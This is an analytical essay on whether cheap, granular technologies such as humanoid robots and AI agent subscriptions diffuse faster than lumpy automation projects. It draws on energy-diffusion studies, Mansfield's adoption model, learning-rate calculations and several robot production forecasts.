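# Does small unit size make robots and AI agents spread faster than large automation projects?

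## Unit size, diffusion, and where robots and AI agents fall

Some technologies, such as solar panels, are sold as millions of small, cheap, near-identical units, while others, such as nuclear plants, are built as a handful of large projects. Energy researchers have found that technologies with a lower price per unit tend to spread faster, and some forecasters expect general-purpose robots and AI agents to do the same. A firm can try one robot or one software subscription and add more if it likes the result, whereas an automated warehouse requires committing tens of millions of dollars at once. But a cheap unit may still need costly changes to the workplace around it or depend on large projects elsewhere, in which case its price would be a poor guide to how quickly the technology spreads.

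Robot forecasts depend heavily on the answer. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids (robots with a roughly human shape) in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Their naive extension of that trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids. For robotic arms, which factories have long used, they estimate a doubling time of 98 months. At that pace, humanoid output would reach only about 27,000 a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider the 75 million highly speculative, since most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. Forecasters still have to pick a growth rate between these two, and the tendency of small units to spread faster is one of the main reasons people give for picking a high one.

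### Granular and lumpy technologies

Unit size is the price or physical scale of the smallest complete item that someone can buy. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, call a technology granular if its units are small and cheap and its use grows by replication, meaning the addition of more units. A lumpy technology has large, expensive, indivisible units, and its makers tend to build bigger units instead of more of them. Granular and lumpy are the ends of a continuum, so a wind turbine is lumpy compared with a light bulb but granular compared with a hydroelectric dam.

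Energy technologies rank much the same by physical size as by price. Wilson and colleagues plotted megawatts per unit against dollars per unit, and the straight-line fits had R² values of 0.84 for devices that use energy and 0.97 for plants that supply it, where 1 is a perfect fit. Size and price are less closely linked for robots. Humanoids differ modestly in size, but their prices range from under $2,000 to a hundred times that, and software has no physical size. Price is therefore the more useful measure for comparing robots, agents and warehouses.

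*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects on the world. This includes self-driving cars and drones as well as factory arms. Some robots do not use AI, such as early robot vacuum cleaners and surgical robots that a surgeon steers remotely. Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical machine, such as a humanoid, a mobile robot or a driverless car. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user and has no body of its own.

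Capital-project automation is automation that a firm buys as one large engineered installation, such as an automated warehouse or a fully automated production line. It may well contain small machines. A retailer might order a thousand mobile robots in one contract, along with the racks, conveyors and control software they need. This purchase is lumpy even though the robots are granular, because no part of the system is much use until most of it works.

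### The S-curve and diffusion time

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among those who could use it. On a chart against time it tends to trace an S, slow at first, steep in the middle and flat at the end. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, describe this shape with two quantities, a growth rate r and a ceiling K. If N is the amount of the technology in use, its growth is

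dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

While N is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and N grows exponentially. As N nears K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. With F for the share N/K, the solution is the logistic curve

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where t is the date and t0 the date at which the share reaches 50%.

Wilson and colleagues measure speed by diffusion time, the time a technology takes to go from 1% to 50% of its market. Rearranging the formula for the curve gives F/(1 − F) = e^(r(t − t0)), where the left side is the number of users for every non-user. At 50% that ratio is 1, so t equals t0. At 1% it is 1/99, and taking logarithms gives r(t − t0) = −ln 99. The diffusion time is therefore ln 99 / r years, or about 4.6/r. An r of 0.23 gives a diffusion time of 20 years, and an r of 0.46 gives 10.

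When r is 0.23, a technology needs about two decades to get from 1% to half its market. More than half of that time, about 10.4 years, is spent going from 1% to 10%, even though the share doubles roughly every three years in this early stretch.

*Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) estimates an average r of about 0.49 for home computers in 31 countries, which means it took a little over nine years to go from 1% to 50% of the eventual buyers. The study also found that, across four consumer products, the speed started high, fell in the middle years and then rose again, so a single r is a simplification even for goods that spread fairly regularly.

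*The dynamics of technology diffusion and the impacts of climate policy instruments* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2013) models how new technologies spread among power stations. Their growth depends on how soon old equipment reaches the end of its life, whether investors choose the new technology to replace it, and whether manufacturers have the capacity to build it. With only two competing technologies, the model's equation reduces to the logistic curve, and these three factors determine r. A low price mainly affects investors' choice, so long-lived old equipment or a shortage of factories can keep r low however attractive the new product is.

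Because r measures speed towards a product's own ceiling, products with different ceilings are hard to compare on the same basis, as *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) notes. A humanoid that went from 1% to 50% of robotics laboratories in four years would have a short diffusion time but would still be rare. Diffusion times also leave out the years before a product reaches 1% of its ceiling. If the market for humanoids were one machine for each of a billion manual workers, the measurement would start at 10 million machines in use, over 600 times the output of 2025.

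### The learning rate

Kleidon and colleagues explain rapid diffusion by a loop: a lower cost brings in more buyers, makers produce more, and the extra production lowers the cost again. The strength of the last link is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. With C1 for the cost of the first unit, the usual formula is

cost = C1 × (cumulative output)^(−b)

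Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A b of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. At that rate, if the first unit of a machine costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the 1,024th about $10,700. The learning rate can also be negative, which means each doubling raises the unit cost.

Mercure and colleagues stress that costs fall with cumulative investment, not with time, and that they do not fall if nobody invests. This favours young products. If humanoids and robotic arms have the same 20% learning rate, and each one's cumulative output doubles at the pace Denain and Rivière estimate for its annual production, the humanoid's cost falls by 36% in a year and the arm's by about 3%.

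Energy researchers usually measure cumulative output in megawatts, which mixes savings from making more units with savings from making each unit bigger. Wilson and colleagues therefore also calculate a "descaled" rate of saving for each doubling in the number of units. For robots, the number of units is already the natural measure.

A more serious error in robot forecasts is to treat falling prices as falling costs. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), the average selling price of humanoids from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell 72%, from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025. Over roughly the same period, the company's average production cost fell only 15%, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan. Almost all of the price cut came from narrowing the gap between price and production cost. A learning rate derived from these prices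 would therefore overstate the decline in costs, and Unitree cannot narrow the gap by that much again.

### Four measures of spread

Forecasts of robots and AI agents mix up four quantities: units shipped per year, units in use, the share of potential users who have the product, and the share of the work the product does.

Headlines tend to report shipments, which can be very different from the number of units in use. Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026) cites a forecast from the market researcher IDC that more than 510,000 humanoids will ship in 2030, with growth of almost 95% a year. The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at about 5 million, nearly nine times the roughly 570,000 arms produced in 2025. For a product whose shipments double every year, the stock is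 only about twice the latest year's shipments, because almost every unit is new.

The share of potential users depends on who counts as one, and it treats a firm with one robot the same as a firm with five hundred. The share of work done is the measure that matters for wages, output and employment, but it is the hardest of the four to measure, and forecasters seldom state it.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A country has 200,000 warehouses and factories, whose staff work a total of 20 billion hours a year. A company sells a robot that replaces 500 hours of human work a year. It ships 1,000 robots in the first year and doubles its shipments every year after that. Each customer buys only five, and no robot wears out within ten years.

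| Year | Shipped that year | In use | Share of sites with robots | Share of work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 7 | 64,000 | 127,000 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 256,000 | 511,000 | 51% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 512,000 | 1,023,000 | 100% | 2.6% |

After seven years of doubling, the robots do about a three-hundredth of the work. After ten, every site in the country owns some, but people still do more than 97% of the work. Measured by share of sites, the product goes from 1% to 50% in between five and six years, which is very fast. Measured by share of work, it passes 1% only in the ninth year, after it has already reached half of sites. This result depends on the assumption that each robot replaces 500 hours of work. If each replaced 5,000 hours, robots would do a quarter of the work by year ten. The example shows only that rapid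 growth in shipments is compatible with almost any effect on work.

### One price scale

The items that forecasters compare span about nine orders of magnitude in price.

| Item | Approximate price of one unit |
|---|---|
| AI agent subscription | $20 a month |
| Quadruped (four-legged robot) | from $1,600 |
| Humanoid | from $1,500; many models $4,000 to $45,000 |
| Industrial robot, arm only | $17,000 to $65,000 |
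| Robot cell with safety equipment | $130,000 to $200,000 |
| Automated warehouse | tens to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Large data centre | billions to tens of billions of dollars |

The basic version of Unitree's Go2 quadruped starts at $1,600 before tax and freight, according to Automated Warehouse's *Unitree launches new personal quadruped for $1600*. With better sensors and a faster processor, the robot costs $2,800.

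Humanoid prices have quickly fallen to the same level. Average selling prices were as high as $200,000 in 2024, according to the Stanford review. By June 2026, China Daily listed the Bumi, a consumer model from Noetix Robotics, at 9,998 yuan (roughly $1,500), less than the four-legged Go2. That month, Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). Industrial models cost more. Astribot's T1 starts at 89,900 yuan, and Leju Robotics sold its Kuavo series at an average of 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) in 2025. The lowest prices are therefore a weak guide to what a working humanoid costs.

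Factory robots have no single price either. I-Connect007 (2026) reports that North American companies ordered 17,995 robots for $1.166 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $65,000 each. The average is much lower in the Japan Robot Association's quarterly statistics, *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), which show that Japanese makers exported 7,499 welding robots for 18.8 billion yen. That is 2.5 million yen each, or about $17,000 at 150 yen to the dollar. The gap is not surprising, because the two averages cover different mixes of machines at different points in the sales chain. Prices for the cheapest machines are falling here too. TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026) reports an arm at about the price of the Bumi.

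A robot arm needs a gripper, fencing, sensors, controls and programming before it can do useful work. A common rule of thumb in the trade is that the complete robot cell costs two to three times as much as the arm. The range in the table applies that multiple to the average North American arm price. The warehouse and data centre rows are order-of-magnitude estimates, because engineers design each project for its site and nobody publishes a list price.

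An item's place on this scale depends on who is buying. A $20-a-month subscription to an AI agent is one of the smallest purchases in the table, but the provider runs the agent in data centres, the largest item.

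## The case that small, cheap units spread faster

The International Energy Agency considers 45 energy technologies critical for meeting climate targets, and 38 of them need much better cost and performance while spreading faster. Wilson and colleagues propose unit size as a way for governments to identify which technologies can do this. They argue that technologies with small, cheap units spread faster than those with large, expensive ones, get cheaper more quickly, need replacing sooner and carry less risk for investors. Each advantage strengthens the others, and the prospect of a growing market attracts more investment. If this holds for machines in general, a humanoid robot that sells for a few thousand dollars should spread much faster than a warehouse system that sells for a hundred million.

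### The energy data

Wilson and colleagues plotted energy technologies as points on a set of charts, with the cost or size of a single unit on the horizontal axis and an outcome such as diffusion time on the vertical axis. They deliberately mixed the sample, including both devices that use energy in homes, transport and industry and plants that supply it. On the chart for speed, the cost axis runs from $1 to $100 billion, and each step is a tenfold increase.

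Technologies with cheaper units tended to have shorter diffusion times. The straight-line fit has an R² of 0.22 and a p-value of 0.0047, so if cost and speed were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear in about one sample in 200. Four other charts cover possible reasons for the difference in speed.

| What the chart compares | R² | p-value | Technologies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
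| Unit cost and diffusion time | 0.22 | 0.0047 | 35 |
| Unit size and learning rate per doubling of capacity | 0.33 | 0.00072 | 31 |
| Unit size and learning rate per doubling of units built | 0.33 | 0.025 | 15 |
| Unit cost and technical lifetime | 0.80 | 0.00000004 | 21 |
| Unit cost and number of component parts | 0.77 | 0.000004 | 17 |

The last column is calculated from the R² and p-value, which together roughly determine the number of points in a straight-line fit with one explanatory variable. The samples are small, and the link with speed has the lowest R² of the five. The strongest links are with lifetime and the number of parts, which matter here only if they make a technology spread faster.

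### Why a small unit might speed things up

The simplest reason is that cheap units are easier to finance. The buyer does not need specialist lenders and gives up fewer other purchases. Planning is also easier because fewer people have to agree. A factory manager may be able to buy a robot arm out of the annual equipment budget, while an automated warehouse needs the board's approval.

Small units also give their makers more practice. Suppose an industry has to build 10 gigawatts of generating capacity. If each unit is one gigawatt, it builds ten, and cumulative output doubles a little over three times after the first unit. If each unit is one kilowatt, it builds 10 million, and output doubles about 23 times. If every doubling cuts the unit cost by 10% in both cases, the last large unit costs about 30% less than the first, and the last small unit costs over 90% less. Wilson and colleagues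 found that the learning rate, the percentage cut in cost per doubling, also tends to be higher for small units, whether they measured cumulative output in megawatts or in units.

Even technologies that end up large usually begin as small units. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, found that units grew larger after a long period of experiments with many smaller ones, and warned against pushing for big units before that period is over.

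But practice is only one source of savings. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, whom Wilson and colleagues cite, attribute over a third of the fall in solar module costs between 2001 and 2012 to bigger module factories. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik found that bigger power plants account for almost three quarters of the cost reductions in American coal power from 1908 to 1970. So building bigger units can also cut costs, and small units get much of their advantage from large factories.

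Short lifetimes give new products more chances to enter a market. Owners replace about 2.5% of their equipment each year if it lasts 40 years, and 20% if it lasts five. Since cheap technologies wear out sooner, a better version can take over quickly. But this helps a newcomer only when the equipment it replaces is short-lived. A new device's five-year life doesn't help it enter the market if it has to wait for a 40-year-old boiler to fail. Short lifetimes also add replacement costs, because a firm that runs 100 robots with five-year lives has to buy 20 a year to keep the same number.

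Simplicity has a similar effect. Cheaper energy-using devices have far fewer parts, so engineers have fewer components to fit together in a redesign. Robots may not follow this pattern. A humanoid now costs about as much as a household appliance, but it needs motors and sensors throughout its body.

The last mechanism is lower risk. Wilson and colleagues assembled data on cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. The risk of an overrun tended to rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants, and to fall with size for solar and wind. They attribute the difference to modular construction, since a bigger solar farm is mostly more of the same panels, and a crew that has installed the first thousand knows how to install the next.

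A big order of small robots could therefore be as low-risk as a solar farm if the machines arrive ready to work and each is useful by itself. But it could be as risky as a dam if engineers have to design the racks, software and traffic rules for that one building.

### How much unit cost explains

Unit cost leaves 78% of the variation in diffusion time unexplained (R² = 0.22). Knowing a technology's unit cost would shrink a forecaster's typical error by only about 12%, compared with guessing the average diffusion time for every technology. An R² of 0.22 also implies a correlation of about 0.47. If both variables are roughly bell-shaped, the cheaper of two randomly chosen technologies spread faster about 65% of the time. That is better than chance but a weak basis for a forecast about any particular product.

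The result is even less useful for comparing robots with each other, because the chart's prices span eleven powers of ten, while a $1,500 humanoid and a $65,000 industrial arm differ by less than two. It is more useful for comparing the humanoid with a $100 million warehouse, which costs about five powers of ten more.

Cars are the clearest exception. They are fairly small and cheap but have the longest diffusion time on the chart, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the changes that cars required in roads and in how people organised their lives. Part of the problem is the definition of a unit. In *Building back better*, Wilson, De Stercke and Zimm (2023) define it as the lowest functional specification of a technology, excluding any infrastructure or other conditions it needs to operate. On that definition, the price of a car leaves out the roads, and the price of a robot arm leaves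 out its fencing and programming. A robot will therefore look more granular on such a chart than it does to someone paying for the whole cell.

Nuclear power and flue gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power station exhaust, are exceptions in the opposite direction. Both have strongly negative learning rates but still spread because governments and institutions backed them. Counting only who has access to electricity also makes solar lanterns look better than they are, because a lantern counts as access just as a grid extension does but does much less for a household.

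### The conditions on the claim

Wilson and colleagues name several conditions for small units to have an advantage. The most basic is that the small units can do the job of the large one. Solar panels and nuclear plants both supply electricity, but no collection of small machines can replace a long-haul flight or a cement works. Using many small units also adds work, because the units have to work together and every purchase takes time and effort. Buyers can reduce that effort by pooling their purchases or paying another company to manage the equipment.

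Standardisation matters because mass production is profitable only once makers agree on a design. Solar installers, for example, can use standard mounting and electrical parts made in a factory instead of on site. Humanoid robot prices differ by a factor of a hundred, which suggests that makers are still some way from a common design. But a standard can entrench the firm that controls it, and it may suit some places badly.

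Infrastructure changes more slowly than products do. Wilson and colleagues estimate that boilers, engines and consumer goods turn over in years, cars and capital equipment in decades, and roads, buildings and the organisation of industry in centuries. A new product can spread quickly if it works with existing infrastructure. Charging points for electric cars are an intermediate case, because builders can add them one at a time. A replacement for the gas network would need central direction and a lot of money before it was useful to anyone.

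Politics has tended to favour large units. Governments have a reason to underwrite expensive projects whose failure would be serious, and a big construction site is visible evidence that they are acting. The makers of insulation, heat pumps and smart meters are scattered over many industries and have less influence, although Wilson and colleagues think that market liberalisation and digital technology have narrowed the gap. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) reduces the list to substitutability, system integration and standardisation. It also accepts that large units sometimes make sense for strategic reasons or because no small alternative exists.

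### Mansfield's twelve innovations

The energy charts leave out profit. An expensive machine that pays for itself in a year should spread faster than a cheap one that saves no money. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge the omission and cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, whose earlier work on industrial innovations included both profit and the size of the investment.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical change and the rate of imitation*, followed twelve innovations through the major firms of four American industries: coal, steel, brewing and railroads. They included the continuous mining machine, the continuous wide strip mill for steel and the tin container for beer. Mansfield's starting point was the firms that had not yet adopted an innovation. If n is the number of firms in the industry and m(t) the number that have adopted by time t, the share of these holdouts that adopts in the next period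 is

λ = [m(t+1) − m(t)] / [n − m(t)]

Mansfield assumed that λ depends on three main things: the share of firms that have already adopted, the profitability of the innovation, and the size of the investment. Each early adopter makes the innovation less uncertain for the rest, so λ should rise as more firms adopt. Without knowing the exact form of this dependence, Mansfield approximated it with a simple polynomial, known as a Taylor expansion, and dropped the terms of third order and above. He also assumed that the squared term in the share of adopters was zero, and that the number of adopters approaches zero as one goes back in time. With F for the share of firms that have adopted, this leaves λ = φ × F, where φ is a constant for each innovation. Adoption then follows

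dF/dt = φ × F × (1 − F)

This is the logistic curve again, with φ in place of the growth rate r. Mansfield fitted the curve to each innovation to estimate its φ, and then explained the differences between them with a second equation:

φ = a + b × π + c × S + error

Here π is profitability, measured as the payback period firms usually demand divided by the innovation's payback period. If firms want their money back within four years and a machine repays it in two, π is 2. S is the initial investment as a percentage of the firm's total assets. The constant a differs between industries because some are quicker to try new things, while b and c are the same for all four.

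Mansfield found that firms took up an innovation faster when it was more profitable and more slowly when it cost more relative to their assets. Metcalfe writes in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that profitability and capital cost typically explained about nine tenths of the variation in adoption rates. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation.

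Mansfield's evidence on size is thin, although his model's fit looks like much stronger support for the small-unit claim than an R² of 0.22. The model estimates six numbers, four industry constants and two slopes, from only twelve innovations, so it would fit well almost automatically. The effect of investment size is also statistically significant only because of one innovation, the tin container. Without it, the data do not reliably show that bigger investments spread more slowly. The effect of profitability does not have this weakness.

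Mansfield's S also differs from the unit cost in the energy charts because it compares the investment with the buyer's wealth. A $150,000 robot cell is 0.015% of the assets of a carmaker worth $1 billion, but 15% of the assets of a supplier worth $1 million.

Mansfield tested some other explanations, including the lifetime of the replaced equipment, and found no significant effect for any of them. This is evidence against the idea that short lifetimes speed up adoption, although a sample of twelve innovations is too small to rule out a modest effect.

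Metcalfe's main criticism is that Mansfield treated profitability and capital cost as fixed. Both change as a technology spreads, because its makers expand their factories and improve the product, and makers of the older technology sometimes improve theirs in response. A low price can therefore be a result of diffusion as well as a cause. The energy charts have the same problem, since they give each technology a single unit cost. Price falls caused by diffusion cannot explain the whole pattern, however, because even a 90% fall moves a technology only one of the eleven steps on the cost axis.

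Mansfield also studied how quickly firms replace their old methods once they start adopting an innovation. Among 30 American railroads, over 70% took more than eight years to switch fully to diesel locomotives, and a tenth took more than 14. The switch was slow even though a railroad can buy locomotives one at a time. Small firms that had started adopting an innovation replaced their old methods at least as quickly as large ones.

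Mansfield's later survey of the field, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, lists obstacles to adoption that have little to do with price. Adoption slows when users need new knowledge or have to behave differently, and when several organisations have to coordinate. Production bottlenecks can also delay it, as they did for the Boeing 707, and so can unions. Some locals of the American painters' union refused to use the spray gun, a small and cheap piece of equipment. Mansfield later took the same approach to industrial robots and flexible manufacturing systems.

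### A larger test

Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) checked the pattern on far more data in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*. They started with 5,990 national records of how technologies spread, from farming and industry to digital products, and kept the 1,750 that fit a logistic curve well. These covered 112 technologies. In the median record, growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling took 27.5 years, which corresponds to about 29 years on the 1%-to-50% measure.

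Small, cheap technologies again spread faster, and the result held when Greene and colleagues used a single median speed for each technology instead of every national record. Standardised products spread faster than customised ones, and simple products faster than complex ones. These results support the energy findings. However, the most expensive technologies spread somewhat faster than those just below them in cost.

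In their results, no combination of technology and country characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. The date of a technology's first sale was a robust predictor, even when they held unit size constant. A product that reached the market a decade later than another had a predicted growth rate about 0.02 higher, compared with a median of 0.16. This gives forecasters a reason, apart from unit size, to expect robots to spread quickly. The data include only technologies that succeeded well enough for someone to keep records of them, so the speeds apply to robots only if robots succeed too.

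The most important result for robots is how adoption differed between individuals and firms. Technologies that individuals adopt spread the fastest overall, but with unit size held constant, firms adopted faster. Individuals probably led overall because households mostly buy small things. When Greene and colleagues looked only at technologies that mainly firms adopt, neither small units nor short lifetimes were associated with faster growth.

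This fits Mansfield's data, in which the effect of investment size among firms depended on one innovation, the tin container. Factories, warehouses and laboratories have bought most robots so far. For such buyers, a low unit price is weak evidence of fast adoption, and the payback period is a better guide. A household robot or a $20 subscription to an AI agent is closer to the products for which the small-unit pattern holds, at least while the person who uses it also pays for it.

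## Forecasts that apply the small-unit pattern to robots

Forecasters rarely use unit size to predict how fast robots will spread. More often they take the learning rate of a small-unit technology, usually solar panels, and apply it to humanoids. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and the research group RethinkX do this explicitly. Banks and consultancies mostly do it implicitly, by forecasting that prices will fall steeply as output grows. The results depend heavily on the learning rate chosen. Over the range Todd cites, a thousandfold increase in output would cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to anywhere from $600 to $60,000.

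### Todd's estimate

*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) estimates how soon robots could become a major part of the workforce if they learned to do most physical jobs. It starts with humanoids that cost $100,000 each and an industry that makes about 10,000 a year. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, which is about the rate for solar and a reasonable middle of the 5% to 40% estimated for other industries. A thousandfold increase in output is ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about $10,000, roughly what it costs to make a car. A humanoid needs only about a tenth of a car's materials, so Todd thinks the cost could eventually reach $1,000. Todd doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine motor control stay hard to make.

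A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about $0.40 an hour in hardware. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year doubles that, and electricity adds about $0.03. The AI is the biggest expense at first, at perhaps $10 an hour. For this figure, Todd assumes the robot processes 180,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an hour at the price of OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the AI expense falls to about a cent an hour in six years. The total would then be below $1 an hour, and possibly below $0.20.

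Todd expects demand at that price to reach about a billion robots a year. To check whether factories could make that many, Todd uses weight to estimate how many robots converted car factories could produce. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks carmakers could reach that rate in perhaps under five years. Without converted factories, an industry that doubled its output every year would need 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

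The car-factory step depends on the world's largest factories already existing and all of them ending car production, not on units being small. Weight is also a crude measure of manufacturing effort, since a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Todd presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct it.

The learning rate is easier to test, and the table repeats the calculation across Todd's range of rates. Producing a billion robots a year would be a 100,000-fold increase in output, or 16.6 doublings.

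| Learning rate | Cost after 10 doublings | Cost after 16.6 doublings | Hardware cost per hour after 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | $43,000 | $2.28 |
| 10% | $35,000 | $17,000 | $1.33 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $2,500 | $0.41 |
| 40% | $600 | $21 | $0.02 |

The cost in the bottom row is too low, because $21 would not buy 80 kilograms of steel. A learning curve has to flatten as the cost approaches that of the materials, but the formula sets no minimum cost.

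The learning rate affects the robot's cost per hour less than it affects the price. Even at a 5% learning rate, hardware and maintenance together cost less than $5 an hour, so under Todd's other assumptions the robot is cheaper than a worker in a rich country at any of these rates. The result depends more on the assumption that the robot runs 24 hours a day and fully replaces a person. If it works only 40 hours a week, its hardware costs about four times as much per hour. Todd says demand will be lower if early robots perform badly, though some jobs, such as moving goods in warehouses, don't need human dexterity.

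### Cumulative and annual output

Todd counts doublings of annual output, but a learning rate applies to cumulative output. The two counts match when output doubles steadily. For example, an industry that has doubled its output every year and makes 10,000 robots this year has made about 20,000 in total. If output keeps doubling, in ten years the industry will make about 10 million a year and will have made about 20 million in total, so both figures will have doubled ten times.

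Annual and cumulative output can double a different number of times when growth is uneven. Suppose carmakers convert their factories and annual output jumps from 10,000 robots to 10 million in a single year. Cumulative output then rises from 20,000 to about 10 million, which is about nine doublings. If the cost falls 20% with each doubling, a robot would cost about $13,500 instead of $10,700. If makers had already built 100,000 robots before the jump, cumulative output would double fewer than seven times, and the cost would be about $22,600.

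Costs also keep falling after annual output stops growing, but more slowly. If 20 million robots have been made and 10 million more are made each year, cumulative output takes two years to double and another four to double again. Ten years at that rate would cut the cost by another 44%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites Todd, does the calculation with cumulative output. It starts from 100,000 humanoids ever made, multiplies that by 100,000 and applies the solar rate to get a 97.5% fall in cost. The starting figure is probably too high, since Denain and Rivière estimate that makers had built only about 21,000 by the end of 2025. With a smaller starting total, the early doublings come sooner, so the cost should fall faster at first than this calculation implies.

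### RethinkX and past disruptions

RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) attributes falling robot prices to the same experience curves that made solar panels and batteries cheap. It adds that costs should fall even faster as robots increasingly build robots, mine the materials and generate the energy. A $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years would supply labour at about $0.25 an hour, before electricity and maintenance.

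Seba, Dorr and Libby of RethinkX argue in *This time, we are the horses* that new technologies have always displaced old ones when they cut costs at least tenfold. They cite LED bulbs, digital cameras and, above all, cars. Horses provided 95% of private vehicle-miles on American roads in 1907 and less than 20% in 1922. A humanoid robot that costs $200,000 over its lifetime and works 20,000 hours costs $10 an hour. The three expect robots to enter the market below that price, and to fall below $1 an hour before 2035 and $0.10 before 2045. They think more than a billion could be at work within two decades.

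The tenfold rule is hard to test because people remember the technologies that succeeded, and a fair test would also need those that looked ten times cheaper but failed. The rule also compares costs for the same useful work, so it applies to robots only once they can do the job. Seba and colleagues accept that the first humanoids will be slower and less adaptable than people, but expect the robots to improve as digital cameras did, while the older industry dismisses them.

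Cars weaken the case that small units spread quickly, because they had the longest diffusion time in the data of Wilson and colleagues. The horse figures suggest faster diffusion. If cars went from 5% to 80% of vehicle-miles in 15 years along a logistic curve, they would have taken about 16 years to go from 1% to 50%. That estimate covers only private travel in one country, and it is still far slower than a forecast of a billion robots a year within five years.

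### Robots that build robots

The forecasts of the fastest growth depend on a feedback loop. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that robots able to do all physical work could build the factories that make more robots. The number of robots would then grow as fast as the whole system could copy itself. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought used two methods to estimate that the first doubling under full automation would take about a year.

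The first estimate starts with American manufacturers, which add value each year equal to about half the value of their physical capital. If they made only more capital, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less, mainly because automated factories could run day and night and AI could manage them better.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock at twice the average pace does six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because the industry would have to build new factories and rushed construction costs more. It then halves that estimate, reasoning that AI would replace the human engineers and managers whose pay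 is part of the robot's cost.

Growth would speed up further as robots got cheaper to make. Forethought says it has no trustworthy experience curve for robots, so it uses figures from other sectors for how many doublings of cumulative production it takes to halve the cost. Its figure for the whole economy is three doublings, a learning rate of about 21%, which is almost the same as solar's. Chemicals range from one to ten doublings, or learning rates of 50% down to 7%. The only figure for robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest, is one doubling, or a 50% learning rate, but ARK gives no raw data for it.

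The group calls the note rough and has limited confidence in its conclusions. The calculation is also weaker evidence about small units than it may seem, because a single humanoid can't copy itself. Forethought expects that copying would take a whole network of factories, with some making parts for the machines that others use. Growth would then depend on whichever part of the network is slowest to expand, which may be a large plant. Forethought names this as one of its big uncertainties.

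### Investor forecasts

In March 2026, Bank of America published one of the most ambitious bank forecasts for humanoid robots. Its analysts expect annual shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. They expect 3 billion humanoids to be in use by 2060, 62% of them in homes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). The 2030 figure is more than twice IDC's forecast of 510,000.

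The bank also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030. If the shipments it forecasts grow at a steady pace between the two dates, cumulative output rises from about 21,000 to about 2.4 million, or almost seven doublings. Halving the cost of parts over seven doublings takes a learning rate of only about 10%. Bank of America therefore expects far more humanoids to sell than IDC does, but its forecasts imply a learning rate only half as high as Todd's.

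Homes account for little of the early demand in this forecast. Bank of America cites an estimate from the market researcher Counterpoint that warehouses, carmakers and other manufacturers will account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027. Greene and colleagues found no link between small units and faster growth among these buyers. The bank bases its case for early demand on ageing workforces, labour shortages and wage growth, which affect the payback period.

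RethinkX reports, as evidence of steep cost declines, that Goldman Sachs found the cost of making humanoids fell by about 40% in a single year, when the bank's analysts had expected 15% to 20%. If output doubled twice that year, in line with the recent pace, the learning rate would be about 23%. The 40% figure is the best support for the solar comparison among the bank figures, although it is an average over very different machines.

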